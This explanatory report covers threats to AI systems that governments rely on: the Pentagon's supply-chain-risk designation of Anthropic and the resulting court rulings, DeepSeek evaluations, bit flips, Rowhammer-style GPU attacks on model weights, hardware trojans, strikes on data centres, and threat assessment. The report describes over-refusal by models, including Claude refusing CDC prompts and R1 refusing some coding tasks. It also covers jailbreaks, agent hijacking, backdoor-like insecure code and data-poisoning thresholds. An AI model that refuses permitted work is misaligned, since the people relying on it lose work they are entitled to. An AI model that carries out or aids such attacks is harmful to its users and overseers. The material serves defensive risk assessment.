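Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month transition for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received the notices the next day.

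Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, gave its reasons in a four-page memorandum while he was also negotiating the contract. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on its terms and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. On 4 March, two days after the date on the memorandum, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

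### Two statutes with different tests

Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on 9 March. Both allow a defence secretary to exclude a supplier in order to reduce a supply chain risk, but they define that risk differently:

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The defence authorisation act for 2011 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
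| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |
| Latest ruling | Designation set aside on 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld on 25 September 2026 |

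Section 3252 came from concern that global supply chains had left military systems open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements". Section 4713 has a wider definition. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes it as rarely used and notes that the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement.

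### Judge Lin's rulings

In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the section 3252 designation. It restored the situation as it was before 27 February but did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. The government appealed, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled on the other law.

The government's argument changed before Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August. On 17 March, Michael had told the court it was reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his second statement a week later, he did not repeat that claim and discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version.

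Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models deployed in national security systems. She also noted that the Pentagon tested each new model and decided when to install it. The government gave no evidence that those tests would miss a change, and didn't claim that its own audit had found anything wrong.

The government could have made a better case on that point. At a July hearing, its lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department couldn't evaluate them like hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The research on Sleeper Agents and TrojAI supports their claim, but that research applies to every supplier's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box".

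The government's remaining claim was that Anthropic was less trustworthy than other suppliers. It cited the company's public statements, its refusal to drop the two limits, and an occasion when one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop that use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company didn't object to it. In Lin's view, open disagreement was not a reasonable basis for fearing secret sabotage. She read section 3252 as covering "covert acts or hacks", not public positions on contract terms.

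She also found procedural failures. The law requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available and to explain this to Congress. Hegseth stated that they weren't, but gave no sign of having considered alternatives. Pentagon rules also called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, and the department used Michael's memorandum instead.

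Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that the government had violated the company's right to due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She based her view of the government's motives partly on its conduct. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security days before calling it a threat, Michael had continued to seek a deal afterwards, and officials were still discussing sensitive work involving Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

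Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar military contractors from doing any business with the company.

### The D.C. Circuit's 2–1 decision

The court in Washington had refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war. The Pentagon could therefore continue to remove Claude despite Lin's injunction.

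The court upheld the designation on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but held that the question under section 4713 is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

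Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that stop it from performing certain tasks. The majority held that this amounts to manipulating the product's design and operation within the ordinary meaning of the statute, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority also noted that such restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users, and that the parties had disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

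The majority's point about training is compatible with Lin's finding that Anthropic couldn't enforce its usage policy by technical means. Lin was describing Anthropic's access to models that the Pentagon had already installed, while the majority was concerned with what Anthropic might train into a model before delivery. A supplier with no remote access could still train the next version to refuse.

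The legal argument depends heavily on the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the nearby words "sabotage" and "maliciously" in the statute show that Congress was concerned only with bad motives. The majority could answer that Congress put "maliciously" before "introduce unwanted function" but not before "manipulate". But if a change made in good faith counts as manipulation, "maliciously" has almost no effect, because the statute would still cover a supplier that innocently introduced an unwanted function.

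Henderson thought the majority's reading was much too broad. She wrote that Congress meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not to penalise an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She warned that under the ruling a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. Her concern is reasonable because every software company decides what its product will and won't do. The statute still requires the secretary to find that an exclusion is necessary for national security, but judges who defer to the secretary on that finding may rarely overturn it.

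The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion about the narrower statute, so both courts can be right about what the two laws mean. Their rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking out, while the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded it for refusing a contract term. Part of the difference is that Lin was also judging Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's attempt to cut the company off from military contractors, which are much harder to explain as a contract dispute.

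The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. It doesn't bar other federal agencies from using Claude.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports the company's argument that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that the statute requires. The majority had considered these omissions harmless, reasoning that hearing from Anthropic first wouldn't have changed Hegseth's decision.

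Foretek (2026) reported that the government opposed the petition on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of wide importance. The petition was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample for such a prediction.

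Anthropic might not get its Pentagon business back even if it wins. According to MeriTalk, Michael said in June that the department was about two-thirds of the way through replacing Claude with other systems, including OpenAI's and Google's. MeriTalk gives the deadline for finishing as 29 September.

Michael repeated on television on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His stated reason was that the company refused to allow uses such as battlefield management and weapons development. That list is broader than the two limits described in Lin's judgment. He was complaining about open refusals and did not suggest that Anthropic had secretly altered anything.

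### Whether an open refusal can be as dangerous as sabotage

The government's best argument is that a refusal in the middle of an operation can do as much harm as sabotage, even if Anthropic is honest. It is also unclear exactly what a rule such as "no lethal autonomous warfare" forbids. An officer might think a person is sufficiently involved in a decision to fire, while the supplier might disagree, or a model trained on the supplier's rule might refuse to help.

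A model can refuse more requests than anyone wants it to. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to correct the problem, and Lin found no sign that anybody had caused it deliberately. The same mistake during a battle would be much more serious, though the CDC was not using Claude Gov, the version meant for national security work.

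Michael also told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Lin considered this an offer to relax a rule and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any wider role in military decisions. She describes the contract fairly, but she doesn't address the fact that a commander would have to wait for the company's answer, even if it always agreed.

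The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. It argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but shouldn't become part of military systems while keeping a "private veto" over lawful operations.

Anthropic's best answer is that the Pentagon could choose not to buy the model if it didn't meet the government's needs. Its lawyer made this argument to the appeals judges, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The government replied in the California case that ordinary procurement powers wouldn't adequately address the use of Claude inside a subcontractor's product. Lin noted that Michael's memorandum hadn't mentioned this problem and that existing rules already restrict the use of excluded companies as subcontractors.

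Refusals are also much easier to test for than sabotage. A declared refusal has no secret trigger, so the Pentagon can give a new model the tasks it needs done and see whether the model does them. Tests won't settle every borderline case, but they can reveal most of the problems. If a system must never refuse a particular task, the Pentagon has good reason to choose another supplier for that system. This is a weaker claim than saying Anthropic might secretly poison its models, and neither ruling identified any evidence that it might.

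If a company accepted every lawful use, the Pentagon would no longer face declared refusals, but it still could not read the model's weights. It would also have to trust the company about updates and what the company's employees had done.

### DeepSeek and the difficulty of proving intent

For customers outside China, the main worry about DeepSeek's models is that the company or the Chinese government might have trained something harmful into the weights. Remote shut-off is less of a concern because customers can download the models and run them without any connection to the company or to China.

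In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with American ones. AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions designed to divert them from their task. With a common jailbreak, that DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many Chinese Communist Party narratives that CAISI judged inaccurate or misleading as the American models did.

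These findings are good reasons not to put such a model in charge of sensitive work, but they are poor evidence of sabotage, because a company that spent less on safety training would produce a model with the same weaknesses. Anyone can exploit a model that is easy to jailbreak, so this gives Beijing no special advantage. The political slant is more likely to be deliberate, but China openly requires public AI services to follow its political line, so the slant isn't a secret loyalty, even if many customers would find it unacceptable. CAISI also belongs to a government that promotes American AI abroad, so it would help if researchers elsewhere repeated the tests.

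The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that irrelevant details in a prompt, such as where the customer was based, could affect the security of code written by DeepSeek's R1. When the prompt contained no politically sensitive words, 19% of R1's answers had serious security flaws. The figure rose to 27.2% when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

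CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested that training the model to follow the Party's line had taught it to associate certain words with something bad, and that this had affected its code. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* found similar side effects of narrow training. The behavior still resembles a backdoor, since an irrelevant word makes the code worse, and it resembles the fictional attack that Banerjee and Aarne describe, in which a coding agent adds subtle bugs for chosen victims.

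The size of the effect doesn't show whether DeepSeek intended it. Most of the code that R1 wrote for Tibet had no serious flaws, and almost a fifth of its code had them anyway, so a deliberate attack of this kind would be unreliable. A careful saboteur might still prefer a small effect because it would look like an accident. The flaws would be more suspicious if they all gave one attacker the same hidden way in. Even then, investigators would want training data or internal instructions that showed DeepSeek's intent. The unproven claim that Pliny the Liberator poisoned R1 through public data wouldn't implicate DeepSeek even if it were true.

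CrowdStrike also found that R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45% of cases. Sometimes the model worked out a full plan in its reasoning and then declined to carry it out. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model itself, so nobody at DeepSeek could have intervened. This supports the D.C. Circuit majority's point that a supplier's training alone can restrict a model even after the supplier has given up all access to it.

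A customer can reject a model without proving intent. If the ministry were choosing a system to write software, the higher rate of flaws would be enough reason to choose a different one, whether Chinese intelligence, careless training or an accident caused it. Intent matters more when a government wants to accuse the supplier of sabotage or needs to predict whether the next version will be worse.

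## Damage from outside, from flipped bits to strikes on data centres

A model can also change or stop working without any supplier, insider or hacker tampering with it. Its weights are stored as electric charge in memory chips, and the damage can range from one flipped bit to the loss of the building that houses the chips.

### What one flipped bit does to a weight

A common format stores each weight in 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. For most values, the number equals

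(−1)^s × (1 + f) × 2^(e − 127)

Here s is the sign bit, f is the fraction, and e is the exponent, a whole number from 0 to 255. For the number 0.5, s and f are zero and e is 126, which is 01111110 in binary, so the value is 2^(126 − 127) = 2^(−1). If the first of those eight bits flips, the exponent becomes 11111110, or 254, and the weight becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. Other flips do far less:

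| Bit that flips in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | About 2.7 × 10^(−20), practically zero |
| Highest exponent bit | About 1.7 × 10^38 |

Most of these changes hardly matter, because each unit in a network typically adds up hundreds or thousands of weighted inputs, and one slightly wrong term barely affects the total. But a weight of 10^38 can produce a term larger than all the others combined. The unit then passes a huge number to every unit connected to it, and the network may give the same answer whatever the input. If a total exceeds about 3.4 × 10^38, the largest number the format can hold, the computer records infinity. Subtracting one infinity from another gives "not a number" (NaN), and arithmetic on a NaN gives another NaN.

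*Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) tested single bit flips in 19 image classifiers. In most of them, 40% to 50% of the weights had a bit that, when flipped, cut accuracy by more than a tenth, and every classifier had at least one weight where a flip cut accuracy by over 90%. Many of the other weights were safe because these networks replace negative totals with zero, which cancels the effect of a weight that has become hugely negative. In a version of one small network that let negative totals through, 99% of the weights were vulnerable. If only the top exponent bit matters and half of the weights are vulnerable, a random flip has about a 1 in 64 chance of doing serious harm.

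Language models usually store weights in 16 bits or fewer. The bfloat16 format keeps all eight exponent bits of the 32-bit format, so flipping the top one can still turn 0.5 into 1.7 × 10^38. Float16 has only five exponent bits, and the same flip gives 32,768. The timing of an error matters too. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, found that errors did more harm while a model was reading the prompt or producing its first token, since everything it writes afterwards builds on those steps.

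Random damage is usually mild but occasionally disastrous. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) tested a small language model 500 times, flipping about 3 in every 10,000 weight bits each time. The model failed badly in 26 trials and stayed close to normal in most of the others. Larger models withstand widespread damage better. In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025), 5,000 flips left a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 4.8% accuracy and a 70-billion-parameter model with 58.4%.

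A model's size doesn't protect it from an attacker who chooses which bit to flip. *SBFA* (2025) reduced both small and large language models to almost zero accuracy with one carefully selected flip. Cosmic rays flip bits at random, so the risk they pose should be estimated separately from the risk of a deliberate attack.

### Error-correcting memory

A high-energy particle that hits a memory chip can disturb the charge that represents a bit. Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra check bits, which let the computer find and reverse such a change.

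A small error-correcting code, for example, has seven positions, four for data and three for check bits. Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7; check 2 covers 2, 3, 6 and 7; and check 4 covers 4, 5, 6 and 7. The computer sets the check bits so that each group contains an even number of ones. If the bit in position 5 flips, checks 1 and 4 fail and check 2 passes. The numbers of the failed checks, 1 and 4, add up to 5, the position of the error. One more check bit, covering all the others, lets the computer distinguish one flip from two.

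Codes of this kind correct one flip in a block and detect two. When a block has two flips, the computer can detect the error but not repair it, so it normally stops the program. Three flips can look like a single flip somewhere else, in which case the computer changes the wrong bit and carries on.

### Chips that calculate wrongly

ECC checks that memory returns what the computer stored, but it doesn't check the arithmetic. A processor with a tiny defect can multiply two numbers wrongly without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption.

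The big internet companies first noticed the problem in ordinary computing. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a faulty processor that made rows go missing from a database. Google's engineers described similar processors that year and called them "mercurial cores". According to the blog post *When the Hardware Lies* (tianpan.co, 2026), these cores gave wrong results only under particular conditions and corrupted encryption keys and database indexes.

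Meta (2025) estimates about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the random bit flips that engineers used to worry about. It attributes the rise to more densely packed chips. During training, a wrong result may turn into a NaN that spreads through the whole cluster and halts it. A wrong but plausible result can be worse, because the chips share it as if it were correct and training appears to continue normally. Meta says such an error can take weeks or months to notice.

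The best recent measurements come from ByteDance's training clusters, in two papers from July 2026. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) in 35 million GPU-hours. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or one every eight days for a training run on 10,000 GPUs. Meta's published figures for a run on 16,000 GPUs also work out at about one every eight days.

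Every fault that Lei and colleagues found was permanent and could recur on the same device. At Meta's rate, a ministry with eight GPUs has about a 0.8% chance of owning at least one bad chip, which could corrupt its rankings repeatedly. The ministry's average wait of almost 28 years for an incident is therefore misleading.

Such chips are hard to detect. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs and found that the usual stress tests missed more than 60% of defective devices. Some gave a wrong result every time the researchers repeated the calculation that had exposed them, while others did so as rarely as once in 100 million repetitions. Testing on arrival isn't enough either, because only a quarter of the faults appeared before the chips went into service, and 40% appeared after about a year.

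ByteDance therefore also checks the arithmetic during training. Suppose a chip multiplies two small tables of numbers:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], A × B = [19 22; 43 50]

The rows of the answer add up to 41 and 93. The computer can also get these totals by adding up the rows of B (11 and 15) and multiplying A by those sums: 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41, and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If the chip had produced 23 instead of 22, the first row would have added up to 42, and the mismatch would have revealed the error. For large tables, this check takes much less work than repeating the multiplication. Rounding also causes small mismatches, so ByteDance's system repeats suspicious calculations when the chip would otherwise be idle. The checks slowed training by 0.86%.

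*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) found that single-bit flips made up a minority of the bit errors in a large simulation of a GPU's circuits, so experiments that flip one bit at a time may be a poor guide to the errors that occur in GPUs.

### GPUHammer and GPUThor

An attacker can flip bits without touching the hardware. Memory chips store bits as charges in rows of cells, and reading one row repeatedly and very rapidly can drain charge from neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets one program alter another's data because the software that separates their memory doesn't stop charge from leaking between rows.

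Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (*GPUHammer*, 2025) were the first to demonstrate this on a separate graphics processor, an NVIDIA A6000 workstation card. With error correction switched off, they caused eight flips in the four sections of memory they tested. They used four of the flips against five well-known image classifiers that stored their weights in float16. Two of the four could hit the top exponent bit of a weight, and either was enough to ruin all five classifiers. One classifier's accuracy fell from 80.26% to 0.02%. The other two flips hit fraction bits and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

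The attacker had to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, which some cloud arrangements allow. ECC would have corrected all of these flips, but systems with this kind of card leave it off by default because it takes up about 6.5% of the memory and slows AI programs by 3% to 10%. The researchers found no flips on a laptop GPU or on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different kind of memory.

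NVIDIA's advice to turn on ECC looked sufficient for about a year. Then Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, hit the vulnerable rows harder and got 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA cards with ECC off. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same block, which is more than ECC can repair. On an A6000 with ECC on, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error disables the GPU until somebody resets it, which can take up to 20 minutes in a cloud. With resets that long, an attacker could keep the card out of service about a quarter of the time. The team also used multi-bit errors to take control of the card's host computer.

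The attack didn't work on the newer cards the team tested, or on those with high-bandwidth memory, the type found in data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100. It is therefore a more immediate danger to workstations and cheaper cloud servers than to the clusters that train leading models. If the ministry runs its assistant on an A6000 that it doesn't share, an attacker would first need to get a program onto the machine, perhaps through a malicious package. Administrators can watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, though the card's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

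Random bit flips mostly damage a model's accuracy, and a ministry would soon notice a ranking assistant that had stopped working. An attacker with enough control over which bits flip could in principle make the same kind of targeted change as someone editing the weights directly. The file on disk would still match its checksum, because only the copy in memory would have changed.

### Hardware trojans

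A hardware trojan is a malicious circuit hidden in a chip. Like a backdoor in a model, it stays inactive until a trigger occurs, such as a rare sequence of inputs. It might then give a wrong result, leak a key or shut the chip down.

Several people could insert a malicious circuit into a chip: an engineer at the company that designs it, a supplier of ready-made circuit blocks, someone who tampers with the design software, or staff at the factory. A change to the design would affect every chip made from it, including those sold to customers the attacker doesn't care about. Someone who intercepted a shipment could instead swap a component only in equipment bound for one ministry.

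Nobody has publicly confirmed a hardware trojan in an AI chip. The best-known accusation concerns the H20, which NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip, but published no technical evidence. NVIDIA replied that its chips contain no backdoors or kill switches.

The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because a trojan would be very hard to find. A modern GPU has tens of billions of transistors, and no tester can try every input. It could also be hard to tell a trojan from a defect. ByteDance's defective GPUs passed ordinary tests and failed only on certain data, much as a chip with a trojan would.

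An investigator could repeat the suspicious calculation on other chips of the same model. Wear or a manufacturing defect would probably affect only one chip, whereas a trojan in the design would produce the same wrong answer on all of them. To detect a trojan, the investigator would need to compare the result with that of a chip of a different design, allowing for small rounding differences between the two.

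### The strikes on Gulf data centres

The clearest case of physical attack came on 1 March 2026, the day after war began with US and Israeli strikes on Iran. Drones struck two of the three "availability zones" in the United Arab Emirates region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. These zones are separate data centres with their own power, cooling and networks. Another strike damaged a site in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, as calling this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider.

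AWS reported that objects hit the building in one zone and started a fire, and that the fire department then cut the power and shut off the backup generators, according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. Firefighting also caused water damage in some places. Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* lists disruption to rented servers, file storage, databases and the console that customers use to manage them. Three large Emirati banks, two payment companies and the ride-hailing service Careem reported problems.

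The reports describe general cloud services, not particular AI systems. But a model running on rented servers in those buildings would have stopped along with everything else.

Some customers also couldn't move their systems away from the damage. Kong, a software company, reports in *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) that it tried to move its service to undamaged zones in Bahrain, but critical AWS services there weren't responding. MongoDB, a database company, told customers in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that their Bahrain systems couldn't run, move elsewhere, or take or restore backups. It marked the incident "resolved" on 3 September to tidy its status page, but explained that the problem was continuing.

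On 15 September, more than six months after the strikes, AWS said it could not restore its Bahrain facility or one of the UAE zones (Hindustan Times, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*, 2026). *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that customers permanently lost data in both countries. AWS was still trying to recover resources in the other two UAE zones and gave no date for full service. *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware) adds that cruise missiles had hit the Bahrain site months after the first attack.

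Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had chosen the Bahrain site because AWS hosted American military work there. AWS declined to comment. If the claim is true, banks and delivery companies suffered because of another customer in the same building. A cloud customer usually has no way to find out which other customers share its building.

### Power, heat, cables and attacks on people

Accidents can do as much damage to a data centre as a drone strike. In September 2025, a fire in the backup batteries of a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon shut down more than 600 public systems. It also destroyed a shared drive on which civil servants kept their files, and the government had no copy elsewhere.

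A heatwave can make cooling fail at a data centre and its backup at the same time. In July 2022, extreme heat shut down both data centres of Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust. Each was supposed to take over if the other failed, but they were in the same city, so the heatwave affected both. Doctors and nurses had to work on paper, and some systems were out for weeks.

Cable failures are often milder because traffic can take another route. When cables in the Red Sea were cut in September 2025, Microsoft rerouted its cloud traffic, and some customers had slower service. A hospital or military base with only one connection couldn't reroute its traffic.

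People are also targets. In 2026, OpenAI's premises and the home of its chief executive, Sam Altman, were attacked. Such violence mainly endangers people, and it won't necessarily interrupt a model that runs in data centres elsewhere. But it could delay repairs if the few engineers who understand a system are hurt or can't get to work.

### Whether the market pays for availability

Banerjee and Aarne's view that the market already protects availability is well supported where failures are frequent and harm the supplier itself. ByteDance accepted slower training to catch faulty chips that were spoiling its own work. AWS built three zones in the UAE so that a fire or power cut in one wouldn't stop service across the region. Even after the strikes, most customers had been able to resume operations in other regions, according to AWS, as quoted by Tom's Hardware.

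AWS designed its availability zones so that services could survive the loss of one, but drones put two out of action on the same day. Cloud contracts commonly limit compensation to a credit on the customer's bill and excuse failures beyond the supplier's control, and many insurance policies exclude war. Much of the loss therefore falls on customers and the people they serve.

Customers could demand better protection and pay for it, but many don't know enough to do so because suppliers rarely tell them which services depend on which buildings. Customers also have no reason to count the harm to others. If one bank's payment system fails, people can use another bank, but when several banks rely on the same provider, they may all fail together, even if each bank's choice was sensible on its own.

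The market does react after an attack. The UAE is considering underground data centres. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the capacity of a five-gigawatt complex planned there, but the companies behind the project still hadn't signed a lease more than a year after announcing it. The delay may have other causes. Even if investors are now pricing in the danger, that doesn't help customers who have already lost their only copy of their data.

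A ministry can't leave wartime service to its supplier's commercial judgement, because war is when the ministry will most need its AI assistant and when the supplier is most likely to be attacked.

### Backup sites, manual work and reduced service

The most obvious protection is a second site. Suppose each site is out of service 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If the two fail independently, both will be down for only

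0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the year, or about 53 minutes

If one outage in ten has a cause that affects both sites, such as a heatwave, a military attack or a bad update, the shared outages alone add up to almost nine hours a year, ten times as much. Placing the sites far apart therefore often helps more than adding a third one nearby. After the March strikes, Red Hat's *AWS Outage* (2026) advised customers to recover from backups in other regions, "ideally in Europe".

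A full second site roughly doubles hardware costs, and the ministry has to keep its data and software up to date in both places. Keeping only the data and weights at the second site is much cheaper, but staff may then need hours or days to get servers running, and servers may be scarce if thousands of other customers need them too. Secrecy rules may also forbid the ministry from storing threat reports abroad. A second copy of the same model contains the same backdoor. A different supplier's model would avoid that, but the ministry would have to test it as well, and its rankings would be slightly different.

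Copies can also guard against wrong answers. The ministry could run each report through the model on two different chips and compare the results, which doubles the computing. Huang and colleagues suggest generating only the first token twice, because errors at that stage do the most harm. This takes less computing but would miss later errors.

When every machine is down, people have to rank the reports by hand. Suppose the ministry gets 3,000 reports a day and each analyst can rank 150. The ministry would need 20 analysts to keep up. If it has kept only eight because the assistant usually does most of the ranking, they can handle 1,200 reports a day, and the other 1,800 will wait. The ministry must either pay for analysts it doesn't usually need or decide beforehand which reports they will read first.

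It also has to practise working without the assistant. Analysts who have relied on it for two years may have lost the habit of judging urgency themselves, and new ones may never have learned to. A day of manual work every three months would take up about 1.6% of a 250-day working year. The work would be slow and unpopular, but it would show whether the paper forms, phone numbers and printed instructions still work.

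Designers can plan in advance for a system to offer a reduced service when it can't offer full service. Kong did this the day after the strikes with a read-only copy of part of its service. Customers could connect to the copy and download their existing settings. The ministry's assistant could fall back on a smaller model on a local server, or list reports by the priority that the sender gave them. The screen should clearly show when the assistant is running in a reduced mode, or analysts will trust the list as usual.

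Planning this takes engineering time, and staff have to test every reduced mode as carefully as the main one. Designers must also decide what counts as safe. Memory with ECC normally stops a program when it finds an error it can't repair, which protects integrity but makes the system less available. Stopping is sensible for a ranking assistant but could be dangerous for a system that controls a ventilator, where a steady default setting may be much safer.

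An attacker may try to force a system into its reduced mode. For example, someone might crash the ministry's GPU every hour so that the ministry has to rely on senders' own priority labels, which are easier to fake than the assistant's rankings. The fallback therefore needs the same access controls and records as the system it replaces.

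## How the threats are assessed before a system is trusted

No organisation can afford every safeguard against tampering, insiders and physical damage, and some safeguards work against each other. For example, an update that closes a security flaw may also introduce a backdoor. Before an organisation relies on an AI system, it therefore has to work out which failures matter most, which safeguards would prevent or limit them, and how good the evidence for those safeguards is.

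### The steps of an assessment

An assessment starts by stating what the organisation wants to protect, in more specific terms than "the model". For example, a hospital that uses AI to pick out urgent scans needs a radiologist to see a brain haemorrhage within minutes. A failure anywhere between the scanner and the radiologist could prevent that, so the assessment has to cover the network, the screens and the staff as well as the model's weights.

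The assessors then list who or what might cause a failure, including fires, floods and faulty chips. For each person, they also list the access that person has or could get. Access is easier to check than motive, because the hospital can find out which technicians are able to change the model's settings but can't predict who will develop a grudge.

Assessors then estimate how much harm a failure would cause, which depends heavily on how soon somebody notices. If the model stops, the radiologists know at once and can read the scans in order of arrival, but if it wrongly ranks one kind of haemorrhage as routine, patients may be harmed for months before anyone notices.

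For each route from a cause to a harm, the assessors note which controls stand in the way. They should count several controls as one if the same person can defeat them all. For example, an approval rule, a log and an alarm count as one control if the same administrator runs all three.

Finally, the assessors ask what evidence shows that each control works. A supplier's written promise is weak evidence. A record of the control in use is better, and a test in which someone tried hard to defeat it is better still. Test results also need interpretation. Suppose a data filter removes 99.9% of poisoned documents. If 250 documents are enough to create a backdoor, as in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, an outsider has to plant 250,000 for that many to get through. In a similar calculation by Banerjee and Aarne for a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens, the poisoned text was only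 0.00029% of the total. An insider who could test documents against the filter beforehand might need little more than the original 250.

Banerjee and Aarne also propose a way to find out how much protection is enough. Testers begin with full access to a company's systems and full knowledge of its defences. In each later round they lose some of these advantages, until the defenders start to catch them. The exercise would use a copy of the training system, because an attack on a real training run could waste millions of dollars. Banerjee and Aarne aren't sure that a copy would be realistic enough.

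The assessment ends with a decision to use the system, limit what it may do, or reject it. An update, a new source of data or a new connection to another system can invalidate that decision, so the organisation has to repeat the relevant steps after each change.

### What the published frameworks cover

NIST, which ran TrojAI's tests, also publishes a detailed classification of attacks on machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. For generative models such as chatbots, it lists four capabilities: control of training data, the ability to query the model, control of documents or web pages that the model will read, and control of the model itself.

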